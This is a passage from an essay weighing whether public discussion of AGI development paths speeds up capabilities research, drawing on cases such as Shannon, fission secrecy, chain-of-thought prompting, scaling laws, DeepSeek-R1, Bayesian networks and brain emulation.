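| Chance of rediscovery per year | Chance that nobody has it after 20 years | Years until the odds are even |
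|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 34 |
| 3% | 54% | 23 |
| 10% | 12% | 7 |
| 50% | practically zero | 1 |

The low rates apply to typical papers, and Clancy uses 10% as an illustrative rate for an important one. Important problems attract more people. The most popular group of related proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. He concludes that science has a lot of redundancy in its main ideas but little in the details. The ideas most likely to be missed are those whose importance people recognise only afterwards, because few people are looking for them.

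A post can speed up research a lot only if it contains an idea that other researchers were far from having but find convincing as soon as they read it. Such ideas exist, but meeting one condition makes the other less likely. When the whole field thinks an approach is promising, plenty of people will act on a good idea about it, but they would soon have had it anyway. An idea about an approach that hardly anyone takes seriously might otherwise take decades to find, but hardly anyone will act on it after reading the post.

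*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) is the largest recent test of Merton's theory. From more than 40 million journal articles, the researchers picked 12,564 that were highly cited and "disruptive", meaning that later papers tended to cite them without citing the work they had built on. They counted two of these papers as multiples if both had displaced the same older paper. Merton's model assumes that discoveries of the same thing arrive independently at a steady rate, which gives a Poisson distribution. In the data, a few older papers were displaced by far more papers than the model predicts, and Merton's own 264 cases show the same pattern. Li and colleagues conclude that his model was wrong but his main claim was right, and that breakthroughs come from their historical context and not from isolated genius.

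That reading is generous, because two papers that displace the same predecessor may contain different ideas, and the method does not measure how long the second discovery would have taken without the first. One of the examples pairs Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA with one by Franklin and Gosling from the same year. Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's data, so the two papers were not fully independent. Still, the example suggests that someone else would have found the double helix before long.

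The evidence that separate teams often find the same idea is stronger for technology. The legal scholar Mark Lemley writes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that surveys of hundreds of significant new technologies show that two or more teams invented almost all of them at nearly the same time. When only one team invented something, it was often because of an accident or an experimental error. These surveys again cover technologies that turned out to matter, but an idea that lets someone build AGI would matter too.

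### The transistor and information theory

The main question in a LessWrong debate about information hazards was whether alignment researchers should think of their ideas as typical or exceptional. The debate began with the complaint that fear of leaking ideas rests on a "great man" theory of science, in which a small group can find something world-changing on its own. One commenter replied that the theory fits some fields well, citing Claude Shannon, who published the basic results of information theory in 1948.

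Shannon showed how to measure information independently of its content. If a source sends symbol $i$ with probability $p_i$, then each symbol carries on average

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

bits, a quantity he called entropy. A noisy telephone line has a capacity, also measured in bits. As long as the source produces information more slowly than the line's capacity, a suitable code can make errors as rare as anyone likes. According to the commenter, engineers before Shannon mostly took it for granted that different kinds of messages needed different kinds of equipment, and nobody else was close to seeing that one number could describe any channel.

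The same commenter contrasted this with the transistor, which Bell Labs researchers built in 1947. Everyone in the industry knew they needed something better than the vacuum tube, and several groups were trying to develop a replacement. Two German physicists in Paris, Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, built a similar device in 1948. Without Bell Labs, transistors would probably have arrived only slightly later.

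Others doubted that Shannon was so far ahead. Someone pointed out that Ralph Hartley had published on the transmission of information in 1928. A sceptic accepted that Shannon's theory may have been a big advance, but asked for one practical task that would have taken at least five years longer without it. The participants settled on error-correcting codes, which add extra bits to a message so that the receiver can repair damage.

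The sceptic thought error-correcting codes had come late because hardly anyone had needed them. A telegraph operator who received "SLRINGTIME" could correct it from context, but an encrypted message has no such context, and Shannon had been one of the first people to work on both encryption and computers. The reply was that telegraph companies had struggled with noisy lines for most of a century and would have benefited from such codes, particularly on transatlantic cables. The reply also pointed out that nobody found an efficient code until Richard Hamming, who shared an office with Shannon, did so within a few years of Shannon's theory.

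Another participant objected that such codes are only practical with digital computers, which had just arrived, and that engineers could have found one by trial and error. The participant also thought the gain was small, since Hamming's code protects four bits of data by sending seven, while sending the data twice with a check bit each time takes ten. A saving of 30% means little when the cost of hardware halves every two or three years, and they suggested the same might apply to small improvements in AI.

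The historical record can't settle whether someone else would have found information theory. Once Shannon had published, anyone working on the same problem had every reason to stop and use his results, so the absence of later rivals is weak evidence that he was needed. The long period before him, when people had the problem and did not solve it, is better evidence. Merton thought others would eventually repeat a genius's discoveries, but that it would take many lesser scientists to do so. On this view, others would have found information theory without Shannon, but probably in pieces and over a longer time.

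The two sides came closest to agreeing on how the problem behind the transistor differed from the one Shannon solved. The people who worked on the transistor could say what they were looking for, whereas few people before Shannon suspected that there was a general problem of communication to solve. Most capabilities research is like the work on the transistor, because companies know which tasks their systems fail at and pay thousands of people to fix those failures. An alignment researcher who notices that the field is asking the wrong question is in a position more like Shannon's, but researchers can easily believe this about themselves and be wrong.

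One participant suggested that if AGI needs a fundamentally new approach, somebody has probably proposed it already, and it has not caught on because it does not work yet, sounds implausible or is hard to understand. An unknown person who names the right approach joins many others whom the field ignores. A leading researcher who names it in a keynote, or someone who releases working code, might have more effect.

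### Chain of thought and the music example

In chain-of-thought prompting, a language model writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. This greatly improves the performance of large models on many reasoning problems. The technique is also very easy to pass on, because a reader needs only one sentence to start using it.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI when it built GPT-3, used this technique as an example in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He wrote that people inside OpenAI had discussed the technique before they trained GPT-3, and that it appeared several times independently within two months of the model's release in 2020. It did not spread further at first because few people had access to GPT-3 and the technique did not work very well yet. He also thought that several people had independently developed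 tools that turn language models into agents, and that these tools became popular before they worked in practice. He was therefore sceptical that any particular person's disclosure of such ideas had made much difference.

If Christiano is right, $T$ for the bare idea was only weeks. He does not list the cases, but he was well placed to know about the discussions at OpenAI. A commenter in the debate about Shannon, who was not an insider, had heard a similar story about Conjecture, an AI company founded by people worried about AI risk. Its staff supposedly came up with chain of thought, decided it was too dangerous to share, and soon saw others publish it. The commenter also remarked that the idea was obvious to any schoolteacher.

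Yet the technique became widely known only after January 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues at Google published a paper that measured its effect on several large models. A convincing demonstration in 2020 might have spread it sooner, but the models of that time were poorly suited to one, so the main obstacle was the lack of a better model. An early post without results would have described an idea that many readers could quickly have come up with themselves.

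By contrast, the idea of treating music as an image, from the 2021 thread, seems to be one that public discussion could have sped up. On the commenter's dates, a post in 2014 could have brought the work forward by at most four years, and that assumes someone would have read it and succeeded at once.

The real limit was probably much lower. In August 2015, Leon Gatys and colleagues published the method that popularized neural style transfer for images, so nobody could have applied it to songs in 2014. In December 2016, Dmitry Ulyanov and Vadim Lebedev published a blog post in which they did roughly what the commenter had in mind, treating the frequency plot of a sound as an image. The gap between the method and its use on sound was therefore about 16 months. The commenter's example shows how easily people can overestimate how far ahead they were, by counting from when they had the idea rather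 than when it became feasible, and by missing work that never became a well-known paper. It does not show that every such gap is short.

### When laboratories publish and when they hold back

In the history of large language models, one company described one method in detail and mostly kept another to itself, so the two cases can be compared.

OpenAI published a long paper about GPT-3 in May 2020 but did not release the model's weights. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, compares case studies of similar models, covering when they appeared, what they needed and how their developers arrived at them. DeepMind had trained a comparable model, Gopher, by about the end of 2020 but did not publish it until December 2021. Researchers outside the large companies could not get the weights of a model the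 size of GPT-3 until Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022.

Cottier concluded that a lack of computing power had held other groups back most, followed by a lack of people with the right expertise. Most developers had also changed GPT-3's design in some way. The method had been public for two years before OPT-175B appeared, so knowing it was evidently not enough. But everyone in the study could read the GPT-3 paper, so we can't tell from these cases how much longer the other groups would have taken without it.

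OpenAI was far less open about o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. When the company presented o1 in September 2024, it said it had used reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, and showed that accuracy on difficult mathematics rose with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning. It did not publish the training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users.

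The Chinese company DeepSeek showed a preview of its own reasoning model two months later. In January 2025 it released DeepSeek-R1, with weights and a paper, and reported results close to o1's in mathematics and programming. The core of the method was to have the model attempt problems whose answers a program could check, and to reinforce the successful attempts. DeepSeek also reported that two more complicated approaches had not worked well for it, including a kind of tree search that many outsiders had suspected o1 used.

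Four months is a short delay for a method that OpenAI was trying to protect. However, DeepSeek had already described the reinforcement-learning algorithm it used for R1 in a February 2024 paper, seven months before anyone outside OpenAI saw o1. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its models, which would have made the work easier. R1 may therefore owe something to independent discovery, o1's example and copying, but nobody has established how much each contributed.

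The difference in cost helps explain why GPT-3 took two years to match and o1 took only four months, so the comparison doesn't show that secrecy makes no difference. To match GPT-3, a group had to train a very large network from scratch, while DeepSeek could start from a strong language model it already had. There were also more capable rivals in 2024 than in 2020.

Still, the case of o1 suggests that demonstrating a result can give rivals more reason to pursue an idea than describing it does. Plenty of researchers had thought of using reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, but they lacked a reason to spend months of work and many chips on it rather than on their other ideas. OpenAI's graphs gave them one by showing that the approach worked and kept improving with more computation. A forum post proposing the same approach in 2022 would have revealed more about the method than OpenAI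 did, but would have given a laboratory much less reason to try it.

A company can hardly avoid giving this kind of evidence, because it has to show its products to sell them. But it can hide the method, and the large laboratories increasingly do. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. The Washington Post reported that year that Google had told its researchers to hold back papers until it had turned the work into products. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on strategically important papers about generative AI.

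Publishing less has not so far given developers a large lead over those who publish more. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best models with downloadable weights were on average about three months behind the best closed ones. The estimate compares the models' performance, not the ideas behind them, so a developer may have caught up by a different route. It is also little evidence of how well a laboratory could protect a method that it never used in a product.

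Longer separations in other sciences suggest that secrecy might matter more the longer it lasts. During the First World War, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late. Citations to the other side's work fell by 85%, and in the studies Clancy reviewed, the two sides' research topics became less similar each year. During the Cold War, American and Soviet mathematicians developed different specialities. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when he asked a Soviet colleague about it and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems.

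AI laboratories are much less isolated than this. Their employees change jobs, they test each other's products, and they are all trying to improve the same abilities. But if they keep publishing less, an idea found by one laboratory may take longer to reach the rest, and a public post containing it would then have a larger $T$ than in 2019. The post would most help developers outside the leading group, while the leader would gain nothing because it already has the idea.

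### The physicists who tried to keep fission quiet

Defenders of silence often point to nuclear physics, as the MIRI employee did in the 2019 thread. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and assigned a patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. When news of uranium fission reached the United States in January 1939, he saw that uranium might make such a reaction possible. Each fission would have to release more than one new neutron so that it could set off several others.

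Szilard asked other physicists not to publish their measurements of the neutrons released by fission. Enrico Fermi, who was working on the same question at Columbia University, disliked the idea but went along with it for a time. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused because, although they thought the proposal reasonable, they believed it came too late, since the American press had already reported related work. In March 1939 they reported that fission released neutrons, and in April they published an estimate of about 3.5 per fission. The Columbia physicists then published too.

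This is one of the clearest cases of independent discovery. Groups in Paris and New York made the same measurement within weeks of each other, because every nuclear physicist who heard about fission could see that it was the next question. By the ordinary measure, the Paris papers had a tiny $T$. But they also drew attention. Within days of the April paper, the Hamburg chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German army about the possibility of a new explosive, and physicists in Britain alerted their own government. The German project might have started later if the physicists had kept quiet, though someone in Germany would very likely have made the measurement that year.

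Physicists kept their results secret more successfully from 1940, once France was at war and then occupied. American physicists agreed to let a committee review sensitive papers, and Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that very pure graphite absorbed few neutrons, which made it suitable for slowing neutrons down in a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite in early 1941 and got a discouraging result, apparently because his sample contained impurities. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce and came mostly from one plant in Norway.

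Many accounts treat this as the great success of the silence, since Fermi's figure might have exposed Bothe's mistake. But according to the historian Mark Walker, German officials had learned that impurities could be the problem, and preferred heavy water because they thought sufficiently pure graphite would cost too much. If so, publishing Fermi's paper might have changed little. Either way, Fermi withheld a precise measurement. The Germans already had the high-level idea of using graphite, but it was no use to them without the right number.

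The silence also hinted at the American bomb project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed in foreign journals that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. Soviet intelligence had other sources, so his letter was not decisive. But it is easy to notice when a few dozen well-known scientists suddenly stop publishing on their own subject, and it would also be easy to notice if a well-known AI researcher who used to explain their timelines now declined to.

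## Deep learning, Bayesian networks and brain emulation as publicly discussed paths

People have argued publicly for decades that deep learning, probabilistic reasoning or brain emulation could lead to AGI. The history of each idea shows who acted on it, how long they took to do so, and whether the arguments or something else persuaded them.

### Early believers in scaling

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1998 that AI was limited mainly by hardware. He compared the retina with robot vision programs that did a similar job, scaled the result up to the whole brain, and concluded that affordable computers would match a human brain in the 2020s. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, points out that Moravec also explained why progress would look sudden. Large enough computers would exist years earlier, but their owners would use them for things like physics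 simulations, and AI researchers would have to wait for prices to fall. This creates an overhang, an unused stock of easy improvements that people can make quickly once someone invests in them.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, is the clearest case of someone persuaded by public discussion. He said in a 2023 interview that he formed his views in about 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. It convinced him that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades, making algorithms that could use large amounts of both increasingly valuable. At the end of 2011 he wrote on his blog that his estimate for when human-level AGI would arrive had a mean of 2028 and a most likely year of 2025.

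But Legg's company, DeepMind, did not build GPT-3. Gwern distinguishes a strong version of the scaling hypothesis, in which researchers who have a design that works on almost anything can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks. In Gwern's view, DeepMind held a weaker version, in which researchers still have to invent the right algorithms one by one, roughly as if rebuilding a mammal's brain module by module. Two organisations can therefore agree that computing power matters but use it very differently.

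Ilya Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI, told a major machine-learning conference in 2014 that a very big network trained on a big dataset was guaranteed to succeed. Many of the people best able to act on this were in the audience or could watch the recording, but for years few of them acted on it. Gwern had been sceptical of such claims when he became interested in AI in 2004, because nobody had a general algorithm that improved with more computation. He changed his mind as the results came in. GPT-3 still surprised him, because he had expected the returns from scaling to start shrinking before models reached that size.

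### What a scaling law says

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Its loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how the loss $L$ changes with the number of weights $N$, and found that for models with enough data and training

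$$\frac{L(2N)}{L(N)}=2^{-0.076}\approx 0.95$$

Doubling the network's size cuts the loss by about 5%, and making it ten times larger cuts the loss by about 16%. The exponent for computation is about 0.05, so ten times as much computation, used efficiently, cuts the loss by about 11%.

These gains were small, but they continued across networks ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion weights, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend bending at the upper end. A company could train some cheap small models, extend the trend line, and estimate the loss of a much bigger model before paying for it. It could not predict particular skills this way. Dario Amodei, who worked on the paper at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, explained this in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*. He compared it to weather, where the averages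 are easier to predict than any particular day.

Nobody has a satisfactory explanation of why the scaling law holds. Amodei called it almost entirely an empirical fact, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still treats the cause as an open question. A forum post in 2015 could have suggested measuring how loss changes with size, but argument alone could not have produced the exponent or shown that the line stays straight over six orders of magnitude, because that required training the models.

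Several groups found similar patterns before Kaplan and colleagues did. Kaplan and colleagues cite work from 2001 that found power laws relating performance to the amount of data. In December 2017, Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu reported similar regularities in translation, language modelling, speech and image recognition. Kaplan and colleagues call this perhaps the closest earlier work to their own, although the two groups disagreed about whether the data should grow faster or slower than the network. In 2019, Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues published a formula for how network size and dataset size jointly affect performance. Scaling laws therefore look much more like the transistor than like information theory, because several teams measured nearly the same thing within about two years.

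### Did talk of short timelines lead OpenAI to scale?

The commenter who "kind of" defended silence in the 2021 LessWrong thread gave this history as the main example. They thought that discussion of short timelines had some effect on scaling-law research, and that this research had some effect on OpenAI's decision to scale its models aggressively. The commenter gave no names or dates, so the claim has to be checked against other evidence.

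The second half of the claim is easier to support. Kaplan and several of his co-authors also worked on GPT-3, which OpenAI announced four months after the scaling paper. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and a measured trend is a good reason to attempt such a large increase. However, OpenAI was already moving towards larger-scale training. The company wrote in 2024 that its founders had realised in early 2017 that AGI would need vast amounts of computing power, and in March 2019 it set up a for-profit arm to raise the money. The scaling laws probably made the investment larger and easier to defend, but OpenAI did not get the idea of scaling from them.

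For the first half, the evidence consists mostly of personal ties:

- Amodei told Patel that by about 2005 he had read Kurzweil and some of Yudkowsky's early writing.
- Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk, disclosed in 2017 that Amodei and Paul Christiano were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as its head.
- Danny Hernandez had worked on forecasting at Open Philanthropy before he joined OpenAI. He and Amodei wrote OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which found that the computation in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. They thank Katja Grace, who founded a project that studies when advanced AI will arrive.
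- Kaplan and colleagues thank Christiano, Hernandez and Ajeya Cotra for discussions and comments on drafts. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy and later in 2020 circulated a long forecast of when transformative AI would arrive.

Some of the people who estimated timelines and some of those who measured scaling knew each other well. But thanking someone for comments on a draft doesn't mean that they inspired the research. The ties also fit private influence at least as well as public influence. People who live in the same house can discuss timelines at home, and would have done so even if nobody had posted about them on LessWrong.

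The participants mostly credit experiments. Amodei said that AGI seemed far away when he read Kurzweil and Yudkowsky, because the AI of the time was nowhere close. AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, changed his mind about the field. He then joined Baidu to work on speech recognition, where the network improved steadily whenever he added layers, trained it for longer or gave it more data. He at first assumed this was specific to speech, but Sutskever persuaded him that it was general by telling him that the models "just want to learn". By 2017 he had seen the same pattern in a computer game and in robotics.

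The accounts differ in the details. Amodei told Patel that the work on GPT-1 had convinced him about language, but he told the investment firm a16z that the moment that gave him confidence was GPT-2, in 2019. In a second interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he described an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It listed seven things that matter, including computation, the amount and variety of data, and training time, and dismissed most clever techniques. He dated it to 2017 but also said that GPT-1, released in June 2018, had just come out. He recalled that even in 2019 he gave scaling only about a 50% chance of working out.

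So his memory for dates is imperfect, and a scientist who now runs an AI company may prefer to credit data over books about the future. But he had read the public arguments by 2005 without being convinced, which is evidence against a large effect from talk alone.

The accounts don't rule out a weaker version of the claim, that years of reading about AGI might make someone quicker to see a general pattern in a speech-recognition experiment, or more likely to think that trends in computation are worth measuring. When Patel asked Amodei why he and Sutskever had extrapolated to general intelligence when so many others had seen similar results, Amodei answered that he didn't know. Nobody can test this weaker claim from interviews, but it describes a more plausible route than a forum post persuading a laboratory.

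Research also influenced discussion. In *On AI and Compute*, a forum writer recalled first taking OpenAI's 2018 figures as evidence that powerful AI was closer than people thought. Grace's project, AI Impacts, published a post warning against that conclusion, and Hernandez commented on a draft of it. If timelines talk and scaling research both increased around 2018, that would not show which one was influencing the other.

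### Gwern's essay and the question of belief

Gwern published his essay after GPT-3, so it can't have influenced the decision to build the model, but it is a more interesting test of whether a public argument could bring in rivals. He estimated that GPT-3 had cost about $5 million to train and had used only about twice the computation of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system from 2017. Google and DeepMind had the chips, money and staff to match it. In his view, they didn't believe it was worth doing, and he quoted Sutskever, who had called conviction the missing ingredient.

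If this is right, a high-level idea could matter a great deal, because a good argument might supply the conviction. But Gwern expected few organisations to change course. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he recalled that the GPT-3 paper had appeared to "no fanfare and much scoffing". In October 2020 he noted that no other published model had exceeded the 17 billion weights of Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which came out before GPT-3.

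But he could see only what companies had published. DeepMind had trained Gopher by about the end of that year, so at least one of the companies he thought uninterested in scaling was already working on it or about to start. There is no evidence that his essay influenced this. DeepMind's staff could read the GPT-3 paper themselves, and it was much stronger evidence than any commentary on it.

On LessWrong, people disagreed about what would have happened if OpenAI had never scaled its models. One commenter took Gwern's description of the rivals at face value and concluded that models of that size might not have appeared for years. Another replied that networks were already growing without OpenAI, that hardware was getting cheaper, and that other companies would have followed the improving results upwards. OpenAI's own trend gives a rough idea of the second view. GPT-3 had about ten times as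 many weights as Turing-NLG. If training computation doubles every 3.4 months, a tenfold increase takes

$$3.4\times\log_2 10\approx 11\text{ months}$$

This is only an illustration, since the trend covers different kinds of system and itself depended on companies being willing to pay. Taken at face value, it suggests that GPT-3 brought models of that size forward by about a year. Public talk about timelines can account for at most part of that year, because the experiments, Sutskever's and Amodei's own convictions, and private conversation also contributed. An effect of some weeks is quite possible, but the evidence doesn't support anything much larger and can't rule out zero.

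### Bayesian networks and hand-designed minds

Judea Pearl's 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* gave AI researchers a practical way to handle uncertainty. Suppose a program reasons about 30 yes-or-no facts. There are $2^{30}$ possible combinations, so a complete table of probabilities needs more than a billion numbers. If each fact depends directly on at most three others, a Bayesian network needs at most

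$$30\times 2^3=240$$

Pearl's book was mainly about how to reason under uncertainty, not how to build AGI. By 2018 he was arguing in interviews and in *The Book of Why* that machines could not reach human-level intelligence without models of cause and effect, and that deep learning was only fitting curves to data.

Many people acted on the 1988 ideas. Researchers soon built networks that diagnosed diseases. Microsoft hired several specialists in the early 1990s, and their research led to the Office Assistant, the animated paperclip that guessed what users were trying to do. Anyone with a desktop computer and some expert knowledge could try the method, and it often worked.

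Work on Bayesian networks then ran into two problems. The first was computing time. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that calculating exact probabilities in a general Bayesian network is NP-hard, which means that with every known method, the computing time grows extremely fast with the size of the network in the worst cases. The second was that someone usually had to choose the variables. A doctor can list symptoms and diseases, but a photograph consists of brightness values, and a network has no node for "cat" unless somebody adds one or finds a way for the program to create it. Deep learning handles this second problem well because training produces useful intermediate quantities without anyone having to specify them.

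Others wanted to design a whole mind. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) in 2000, when he still wanted to build AGI as soon as possible. He published his designs openly. *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001) described a system that would improve its own code, and *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, written in 2002, divided a mind into code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Yudkowsky treated Bayesian probability as the standard for good reasoning, but these designs were not Bayesian networks. By about 2003 he had concluded that a very intelligent machine would not automatically be moral, and the institute turned to alignment.

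Nobody built a working system from these designs. The designs described what each layer should do but mostly left out the algorithms for doing it, so readers had no small experiment to start with. An AI company in 2002 would have gained little from reading them.

Two longer projects allow a rough comparison between openness and secrecy. Ben Goertzel and his colleagues released OpenCog, which combines probabilistic logic with other hand-designed components, as open-source software in 2008. Douglas Lenat's Cyc began in 1984, and its staff typed in millions of rules about everyday life, most of which stayed proprietary. Neither has produced AGI, and OpenCog got no closer to it than Cyc did. Two projects can't prove much, but this suggests that their approach was the main obstacle.

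The history of Bayesian networks contradicts one reason people give for thinking that discussing development paths is harmless, which is that capable people are unlikely to read and implement a published idea. Capable people read about Bayesian networks and implemented them within a few years, so $p_{\text{read}}$ and $p_{\text{implement}}$ in the formula for the expected speed-up were high. Only $p_{\text{succeed}}$, the chance that the approach would produce AGI, was low. Years of harmless discussion of an unproductive path are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if someone published a productive one.

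The case does support the point from the 2019 thread that alignment researchers' theories of how to build AGI are probably wrong. In the LessWrong debate about information hazards, one participant said that deep learning's success had surprised the community. People around MIRI had emphasised logic, provability and self-improvement, none of which mattered much for the systems that worked. Someone replied that well-informed people should already have considered machine learning a plausible path, though perhaps not a very likely one. If Yudkowsky had kept his early designs private, capabilities research would have lost almost nothing.

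Bayesian networks did help deep learning for a few years, however. In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh found a fast way to train "deep belief nets", which combined many-layered neural networks with ideas from Bayesian networks. Their paper helped revive interest in deep learning, though researchers later dropped most of the probabilistic methods.

### Whole brain emulation

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec described copying a human mind into a computer, so he publicly promoted two of the three paths. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published the most detailed plan, *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, in 2008. They described how to scan a brain by preserving it, cutting it into extremely thin slices, photographing the slices under microscopes and tracing every neuron through the images.

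Sandberg and Bostrom openly acknowledged in the roadmap how much was unknown. They estimated that running a human brain in real time takes about $10^{18}$ operations per second if a simple model of each neuron is enough, and about $10^{22}$, or 10,000 times as much, if the model has to include the detailed electrical behaviour of each cell's branches. Finer chemical detail would raise the figure further.

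Few if any large projects appear to have started because of the roadmap. Henry Markram had already begun the Blue Brain Project, which simulated pieces of rodent brain, in 2005. He said in 2009 that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years, and the European Union later funded the Human Brain Project, which he had proposed. It ran from 2013 to 2023 and did not produce a simulated human brain. Governments and foundations have funded brain mapping mostly to understand the brain and treat its diseases.

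Mapping has nevertheless advanced a long way. Biologists published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections, and in 2025 another group released a single map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex with more than 500 million connections, along with recordings of tens of thousands of its neurons responding as the mouse watched videos. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, about 600,000 times as many as the fly's.

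Emulation lags behind mapping. Researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram for almost 40 years, but nobody has simulated everything the worm does, partly because the diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is or how it changes. Philip Shiu and colleagues did better with the fly in 2024. They gave every neuron in the map the same very simple behaviour and correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. In November 2025 American and Japanese researchers reported a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Its wiring is based on general data about mouse brains rather than on any individual mouse. Measuring a particular brain well enough to emulate it is still very hard, and is becoming a bigger obstacle than computing power.

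### How promoting emulation could produce another kind of AI

Some people concerned about AI risk have wanted emulation to come first. An emulated person would start with human motives, and other people would have some idea of what to expect from them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom warned that trying to bring this about might backfire because of what he called technology coupling, where developing one technology tends to lead to another. The process would work like this:

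1. Advocates persuade funders that emulation is a good route to AGI.
2. The money pays for better scans and better models of neurons.
3. Long before anyone can emulate a whole brain, researchers discover some of the principles by which brains learn.
4. AI developers build those principles into their own systems and use ordinary engineering for everything else.
5. The resulting brain-inspired AI, which Bostrom calls neuromorphic, arrives before the first emulation.

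The coupling arises because the third and fourth steps require less knowledge of the brain than a complete emulation does. Suppose an emulation requires 20 discoveries about the brain, and an AI developer could use any three of them. The developer can then start while the emulation project still needs 17 more. Neuromorphic AI would also lack the human motives that made emulation attractive, because a learning rule borrowed from the brain doesn't include them. Bostrom thought it might be the worst of the options for safety, because its designers would be combining parts they did not fully understand.

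The fourth step has precedents. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima based an image-recognition network on what biologists had learned about the visual cortex of cats, and the convolutional networks that later succeeded at image recognition, including AlexNet, have a similar structure. Gwern described DeepMind's reliance on neuroscience in similar terms. His *'AI scaling' directory* also lists his 2018 proposal, "WBE and DRL: a Middle Way of Imitation Learning", which suggested training neural networks on recordings of brain activity. This would use brain data without emulating anyone.

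Developers built large language models without a brain map, though, which weakens the warning in its original form. Increasingly, AI has helped neuroscience instead. The fly and mouse maps depended on neural networks that trace cells through millions of microscope images, which would take people far too long by hand. The evidence that progress in AI is making emulation easier is much clearer than the evidence that emulation research is speeding up AI.

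The coupling could still matter for particular discoveries. Amodei acknowledged in his second interview with Patel that models train on trillions of words while people learn from far fewer, and said he did not fully understand the difference. If brain research explained how people learn so much from so little, every AI company would want to apply the explanation, and a few small training runs might be enough to test whether it helped. Someone who argues for more funding for brain mapping should count this possibility as a downside even if they care only about emulation. The downside is small as long as nobody knows which measurements would lead to such an explanation.

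Moravec's work shows that arguments from one path can also be used in another without any new technology. He used the brain to estimate how much computing power AGI would need, and readers with no interest in copying brains could use the same figure to predict when large neural networks would become interesting. As a small example, OpenAI referred readers to his article in a 2019 addendum to its figures on computation, although it cited the article for its history of computing in AI, not for his predictions.

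### What made the difference

| | Deep learning | Bayesian networks and hand-designed systems | Whole brain emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people published | Arguments by the 1990s, results from 2012, scaling laws from 2017 | Mathematics by 1988, designs by 2001, OpenCog's code in 2008 | A step-by-step roadmap in 2008 |
| Cost of a first useful trial | Two graphics cards at about $500 each for AlexNet | A desktop computer and an expert's time | Years of microscopy for even a very small brain |
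| Cost of a serious test of the path | About $5 million for GPT-3, far more since | Unclear, because the designs left out key algorithms | Probably billions of dollars for a human brain |
| First partial results | Better image and speech recognition at once, then gains with each increase in size | Useful diagnosis within a few years, then little progress towards general skills | Scientific knowledge after years, but no general skills so far |

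Deep learning succeeded because each increase in size produced a better system, which gave someone a reason to pay for the next increase. A student could start with two graphics cards and no beliefs about AGI, whereas an emulation project needs backers who will keep believing in it for decades before they get anything like an intelligent machine. The amount of public detail doesn't explain which path succeeded, since Bayesian networks came with complete mathematics and the emulation roadmap described the necessary steps in more detail than any early argument for scaling did.

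Public arguments could probably have influenced capabilities research most in about 2019 and 2020. By then, the next step in deep learning was too expensive for a curious individual but still cheap for a large company, and results had made the scaling hypothesis plausible without convincing most managers. Before AlexNet, even a correct argument had little evidence behind it. By the time ChatGPT became popular in late 2022, the companies that could afford to scale no longer needed public arguments to convince them that scaling worked.

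## How discussion draws money, talent and rivals

Public discussion of AGI can speed up capabilities research even if nobody copies a technical idea from it. People who hear that AGI is near, or that it would give its owner enormous power, may start, fund or join a company, or work faster to build it before a rival does. This is an attention hazard, and warnings can cause it as easily as sales pitches can, because an ambitious reader who hears that a technology could end the world also learns that serious people expect it to work.

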